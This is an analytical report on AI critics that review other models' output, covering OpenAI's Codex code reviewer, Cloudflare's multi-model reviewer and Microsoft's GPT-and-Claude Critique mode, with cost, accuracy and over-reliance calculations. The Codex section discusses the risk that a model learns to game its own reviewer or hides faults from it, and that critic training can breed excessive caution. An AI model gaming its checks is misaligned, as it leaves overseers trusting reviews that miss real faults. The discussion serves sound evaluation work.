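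*Lost in Stories* and *Finding Flawed Fictions* both change a story's content but not the order in which it is presented. A developer could test whether a critic responds to order by swapping two paragraphs in reports that the critic has approved. The facts, sentences and total length stay the same, so a critic that gives the swapped version the same score is probably not following the line of thought. *DramaGrow* (2026) uses a similar paired design, with 120 interventions in AI-written drama series. It applies different rules to verifiable errors, questions on which most people agree and questions on which they don't, so that a judge isn't marked wrong over a matter of taste.

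A common reply to the objection is that critics should answer narrow yes-or-no questions instead of giving broad ratings. A critic asked "Does this sentence mention a person nobody has introduced?" has less scope to rely on a general impression than one asked "How coherent is this text, from 1 to 5?" Rao and Callison-Burch report that CheckEval, which replaces ratings with checklists of such yes-or-no questions, raises agreement. BooookScore and the checker in *Lost in Stories* also use narrow questions.

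Asking a critic about one quality at a time is not enough by itself. Rao and Callison-Burch gave language-model judges either one criterion or the whole rubric at once, and in both cases the judges agreed with each other more than with people. A narrow question can also be too hard, as "Does this story contradict itself?" was for most models on the longer fairy tales.

A critic that asks only narrow questions can miss faults that no single sentence contains. In the passage that drifts from Hodgkin to mushrooms, each sentence follows from the one before and none contradicts another, so the passage would pass a checklist applied only to neighbouring sentences. The critic also needs a question about the whole text, such as whether the last sentence still relates to the subject of the first.

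## What has review by a second model achieved in products?

Researchers can count the errors a critic misses if they planted the errors themselves or have an answer key. In everyday use nobody knows all the faults in advance, so companies mostly report what people did with a critic's comments, which doesn't show what share of the faults it caught. But everyday use does involve drawbacks that most experiments ignore, such as the time it takes to check a comment and the temptation for users to stop checking the work themselves.

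### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes and reviews code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained it to review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Codex reviews every pull request within OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

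Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the lines that a change added or removed, perhaps with a little of the surrounding code. This is fast but misses many faults. For example, if an engineer changes a function to expect a delay in milliseconds instead of seconds, the new lines look correct, but another file still supplies seconds. A reviewer with access to the whole repository can search for every use of the function, and one that can also run code can confirm that the delay is wrong.

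When OpenAI gave GPT-5 both abilities, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training for review further reduced the share of incorrect and unimportant comments. Engineers produced these results by judging comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was right. CriticGPT influenced the methods, but the team considered it unsuitable for practical use because its developers had designed it for simpler tasks.

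Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms, since engineers tend to bypass a noisy reviewer. Their rule is that a comment should have the highest possible value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The next table applies the rule to four invented comments, in minutes of an engineer's time. In each case, a false alarm takes up 15 minutes on top of the time spent checking it.

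| Comment | Chance it is right | Minutes saved if right | Minutes to check | Worth in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some customers will pay twice | 40% | 300 | 60 | +51 |
| A database query will be slow | 60% | 60 | 10 | +20 |
| The same query, but the reviewer is less sure | 30% | 60 | 10 | −2.5 |
| A note in the code has a spelling mistake | 95% | 1 | 1 | −0.8 |

The first comment is worth the most, even though it is probably wrong and takes an hour to check. The last is almost certainly right but not worth making. The reviewer should comment on the slow query only if the chance of being right is above a third. A difficult comment can realistically take an hour to check. Trębacz once dismissed a comment from Codex, then investigated for an hour and found that it was correct.

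The rule works only if the reviewer can estimate how likely it is to be right. The consequences of errors also differ between projects, and a spelling mistake matters more in a public manual than in a researcher's private notebook. OpenAI therefore lets teams set their own guidelines, which can range from reporting only the most certain and critical faults to reporting everything the reviewer can find.

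### What engineers did with the comments

Codex's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Engineers changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests.

Neither percentage measures flag precision, because an engineer might make a needless change to settle a comment, particularly when Codex can make the change for them, or might leave a real fault for later. The seven-point gap could mean that the reviewer's comments on AI-written code are less accurate, or that people are less inclined to improve code they didn't write. More than 80% of engineers' reactions to comments were positive, but this counts only the comments that someone reacted to.

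In a second test, Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer different amounts of computation and measured how many faults it found out of those people had already confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the computation the generator had used, it found a large share of the serious ones. But it consistently found a smaller share in AI-written code than in human-written code, and its performance fell more on AI-written code when its computation was cut.

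This result could mean that Codex has trouble seeing its own mistakes, or that its mistakes are harder for any reviewer to find. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that a difference in difficulty is the reason. Having another developer's model review both sets of code would help to settle the question.

The test also can't reveal faults that both an earlier OpenAI review model and its successor overlook. The list of known faults came from the earlier model's comments, which people had then confirmed, so it leaves out any fault that model missed.

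### One critic for training and another for users

OpenAI also uses automated checks to train Codex to write code, but treats them as a separate task from reviewing code for engineers. In training, a false alarm wastes nobody's time, so the checks can be oversensitive in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. They can also use extra information about each task to judge whether the code does exactly what it should. A model that reviews code for engineers usually has to infer the author's intent from an incomplete description, and it shouldn't rely too heavily on that inference.

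Trębacz and colleagues expect that a single critic could fail at both jobs. A generator trained too heavily to satisfy its critic may develop habits, such as excessive caution or a stilted style, that make its code harder to review and annoy its users.

The generator and the reviewer that engineers use are the same underlying Codex model performing different tasks. This arrangement falls between a fresh session and a separately trained critic, because the model has been trained to review, but the reviewer shares everything it has learned with the generator.

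Trębacz acknowledged in the talk that Codex might by default write code with flaws that its own reviewer doesn't catch, and the published account raises the possibility that the model learns to game its own checks. OpenAI can't measure this directly, so it compares how often the reviewer raises useful points on AI-written and human-written code. It concludes that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" on both.

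That is a fair description of 46% against 53%, but the comparison can't rule out the risk that Codex writes faults in a form its reviewer never notices. Such faults would draw no comments, so they would lower the catch rate without affecting the share of comments that lead to a change. Detecting them would take planted faults, an outside reviewer, or records of what goes wrong after release.

The product has grown since that account. OpenAI's current guide, *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex*, covers a separate Security Review as well as the general Code Review. Engineers can request either in a comment, turn on automatic reviews and write their own review rules. In September 2026, Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* pointed to a report by the technology site The New Stack that OpenAI had given an AI this power. The power to block changes the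 calculation in the formula, because a false alarm then holds up the work until someone overturns it.

### Cost, delay and false alarms at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has published much more detailed figures on what AI code review costs. Its reviewer combines general-purpose models from several developers, none of which Cloudflare trained for the task. Up to seven models each review one aspect of a change, such as security or performance. A coordinator, which uses Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4, then removes duplicates, drops doubtful findings and decides whether to approve the change. Cloudflare's engineers also use AI to write code, so the degree of separation between generator and critic varies from one change to the next.

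Cloudflare's AI code review system carried out 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes between 10 March and 9 April 2026, according to the company's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). The depth of a review depends mainly on the size of the change, but any change to security-sensitive files gets a full review.

| Depth of review | Typical change | Reviews | Average cost | 99% cost less than |
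|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines | 24,529 | $0.20 | $0.74 |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines | 27,558 | $0.67 | $1.95 |
| Full | More than 100 lines | 78,611 | $1.68 | $5.05 |

The overall average cost was $1.19 per review. Since the system reviews a change again whenever its author revises it, the average change went through 2.7 reviews and cost about $3.25. For the whole company, that comes to roughly $156,000 a month.

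Cloudflare's median AI review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds, and 99% finished within 10 minutes and 21 seconds. Previously, engineers had often waited hours for a colleague's first comments. Some engineers still cancelled AI reviews because a model that was still reasoning looked as if it had crashed. Cloudflare nearly eliminated this problem by printing a message every 30 seconds to show that the model was running.

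Checking the findings probably costs more than running the models. The system reported 1.2 findings per review on average. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour and each finding takes five minutes to check, that comes to $10 per review, more than eight times the cost of the computation. Halving the number of false alarms could therefore save more money than halving the price of the models.

Cloudflare's first attempt, like the older reviewers that OpenAI criticised, gave a model only the changed lines and rough instructions. The model produced vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and recommended adding error handling to functions that already had it. The most effective remedy was to tell each model what to leave out. The security reviewer's instructions, for example, exclude theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions, and faults in code that the change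 doesn't affect. The coordinator also checks uncertain findings by reading the code.

Cloudflare also set the system to lean towards approval. It can still approve an otherwise clean change that has one warning, but it withdraws approval if there are several related warnings and blocks the change if there is a single critical finding. Engineers can override a block by writing "break glass" in a comment, which they did 288 times, on 0.6% of the changes.

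That figure isn't a false-alarm rate, because the system doesn't block most changes, so they never need an override. The share of blocked changes that engineers overrode would be more informative. Engineers also use the override for urgent repairs or when a model provider is down. An engineer who disagrees with a finding can instead reply "won't fix", and the system treats it as resolved.

The total of 159,103 findings also doesn't measure how many real faults the system caught. The system must repeat any finding that the author hasn't yet fixed, so the total can include the same fault several times. Of the findings that Cloudflare lists by reviewer, about 5% were critical, 40% were warnings and 55% were suggestions, and by OpenAI's rule some suggestions might not be worth an engineer's time. Cloudflare calls the reviewer's accuracy impressive but doesn't report what share of its findings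 were right.

Some faults remain difficult for Cloudflare's AI reviewers to find, however much the company spends. The reviewers often lack information about why a system is designed as it is, can't confirm that every other program has been updated to handle a change, and have trouble with faults that appear only when events happen in a particular order. Cloudflare doesn't regard them as a replacement for human review.

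### Microsoft's Critique: GPT drafts and Claude reviews

Microsoft uses a model from a different developer to review research reports. In the Critique mode of its Researcher agent, GPT plans the work, searches for sources and writes a draft. Claude then reviews the draft against a rubric and writes the improved report. The rubric covers whether the sources are reputable and suit the subject, whether the report fully answers the request, and whether a precise citation to a reliable source supports each key claim.

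Critique uses Claude, a general-purpose model not trained for review, to check the output of a model with a very different origin. It therefore tests the effect of a difference in origin, while OpenAI's reviewer, which has the same origin as the model it checks, tests the effect of training for review.

Microsoft evaluated Critique on DRACO (Deep Research Accuracy, Completeness, and Objectivity), a benchmark that researchers from academia and the AI search company Perplexity released in February 2026. Its 100 research tasks are based on anonymised requests from real users and cover ten domains, including medicine, law and technology. A model grades each report against a rubric written for that task. Microsoft ran every task five times and used GPT-5.2 as the judge.

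Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best system in the DRACO paper, which was Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6. The standard error was 1.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.3 to 10.7 points. Microsoft also gives the lead as 13.88% in relative terms, which implies scores of roughly 57 and 50.

Press coverage simplified this claim. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude* quotes Microsoft as saying that Researcher "now scores 13.8% higher" on DRACO. That figure is Researcher's lead over Perplexity's product, though a reader could easily take it as the improvement over Researcher without Critique. Researcher and Perplexity's product differ in many ways besides the reviewer, including the model that writes the draft and the way they search.

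The comparison with single-model Researcher is a better test of the review step. According to gauravanand, Critique raised the score for breadth and depth of analysis by 3.33 points, presentation by 3.04 and factual accuracy by 2.58. Citation quality also improved, but by less than breadth and depth. All four gains were statistically significant. If the total score is a weighted average of these four, the reviewer added at most 3.33 points, less than half of the lead over Perplexity.

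Factual accuracy improved less than breadth or presentation, although checking facts is the most obvious reason to use a second model. Microsoft attributes the better citations mainly to better use of sources the system already had, rather than to a wider range of sources. A reviewer can, for example, remove a claim that none of those sources supports, but it would have more trouble correcting a draft whose sources are all wrong.

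The gain was statistically significant in eight of the ten domains. The exceptions were academic questions (p = 0.27) and "needle in a haystack" questions (p = 0.16), where scores varied a great deal. Domains averaged only about ten tasks each, so Critique may still help with these two kinds of question, but the evidence is weaker.

### What the DRACO test leaves open

Microsoft's use of a GPT model as judge probably didn't exaggerate the gain from Critique. Models often favour text from their own family, but Claude writes Critique's final version. If single-model Researcher used GPT throughout, as seems likely, a judge that favoured GPT's writing would have preferred the reports without Critique, and Microsoft's test would understate the gain. The same bias could have worked in Microsoft's favour in the comparison with Perplexity's system, which ran on Claude. The DRACO paper used three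 judge models, and Microsoft chose the strictest. Strictness doesn't prevent favouritism, and results from the other two would have shown how much the choice mattered.

Another concern is that Microsoft's rubric for the reviewer resembles the benchmark's criteria. Both reward completeness, accuracy and good citations. This overlap is reasonable because users want those qualities too, but the judge may also reward extra material that readers would find unnecessary. Microsoft didn't report whether people preferred the revised reports.

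Microsoft compared a draft that Claude had reviewed and rewritten with the output of a single-model system. It did not report the most important comparison, with a draft that GPT had written and then reviewed and rewritten itself in a fresh session. A second pass alone can improve a text, as it did in the writing experiments by Kim, Khalifa and colleagues.

The gain of about three points could therefore have three sources: the second pass itself, the review rubric, or the use of another developer's model. A fair test would have GPT review with the same rubric, sources and amount of computation as Claude. Any remaining advantage for Claude would come from the change of model, but the reason might be that Claude is the better editor rather than that it brings a fresh perspective. Running the pair in reverse, with Claude drafting and GPT reviewing, would help to separate these explanations.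 Microsoft told Petri's readers that it expects the workflow to run in both directions eventually, so it may be able to make that comparison.

The average score can also rise even if some reports get worse, for example if Claude corrects five drafts and introduces an error into a sixth. Microsoft did not publish how many errors Claude removed or how many it added. Those numbers matter more than an average gain of three points to someone who has to rely on a particular report.

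Researcher also offers a mode called Council, in which GPT and Claude each write a complete report and a third step summarises where they agree and differ. Users have more to read, but they can see disagreements that Critique would have settled beforehand. Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it seems, since models from different developers share many mistakes.

Critique is still an early-access feature. *Critique in Researcher* (2026), an entry in Microsoft's product roadmap, lists it as "in development", with general release moved from July to December 2026. Until then, users need a Copilot licence and access to Frontier, Microsoft's programme for trying unfinished features. According to Microsoft's user guide, Critique runs by default in Researcher's automatic mode, but only if an administrator has allowed Anthropic's models.

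### The danger of a clean review

People usually give a critic's comments some scrutiny, because somebody has to decide what to do about them. A review without comments gives people nothing to examine, and such reviews are common. At OpenAI, the reviewer left no comment on 64% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex.

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", because a team may treat a clean review as a guarantee that the code is safe. Trębacz said in the talk that OpenAI had already begun to see people rely on the reviewer this way, though the problem wasn't yet prominent. Cloudflare's system gives a stronger signal of safety, because it formally approves changes it classifies as clean.

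A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 200 of 1,000 proposed changes contain a serious fault. If the critic catches a share d of the faults and the engineer catches a share h of those that remain, the number that get through is

200 × (1 − d) × (1 − h).

The table is based on the assumptions that a careful engineer catches half of the faults and that an engineer who trusts the critic catches only a tenth of the faults the critic missed.

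| Who checks | Critic's catch rate | Engineer's catch rate | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful engineer alone | – | 50% | 100 |
| Critic and careful engineer | 60% | 50% | 40 |
| Critic and trusting engineer | 60% | 10% | 72 |
| Weaker critic and trusting engineer | 40% | 10% | 108 |

Over-reliance cancels more than half of the better critic's benefit, and with the weaker critic it lets more faults through than if the company had no critic. On these assumptions, a critic has to catch at least 44% of the faults to make up for the engineer's lapse in attention. The second row is probably too optimistic, because the faults that a critic misses may also be hard for a careful person to spot.

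OpenAI reports that fewer pull requests now need a bug fix after engineers merge them into the main code. This is a better measure than the number of review comments because it reflects faults that nobody caught before merging. But OpenAI gives no figures, and other changes may have contributed. The measure also includes only faults that somebody later discovers, so it could fall while the real number of faults stays the same if people also examine the code less closely after release.

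Outside software, there is little evidence on how people use such checks. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, November 2026) reported that British business leaders were using one AI to check the facts in another's output. In a survey of UK leaders by the research company GWI, 81% used AI as an everyday tool, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Financial losses followed for 26%, which the article mistakenly describes as "more than half".

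These percentages describe the use of AI in general, so they can't show whether review by a second model made bad decisions more or less likely. They also rely on leaders' own accounts of their mistakes, which leave out any that nobody noticed. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) covers another survey, in which executives were twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to trust AI. If executives are also more likely to trust AI reviewers, a review that finds no problems may most influence the people who are furthest from the work and least able to check it.

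A company could measure over-reliance directly by asking people to review faulty changes or reports that its critic had passed, and showing the critic's approval to only half of those people. If the people who saw the approval caught fewer faults, the difference would measure how many they missed because they trusted the critic. None of OpenAI, Cloudflare and Microsoft reports such a test in its account of its AI reviewer.
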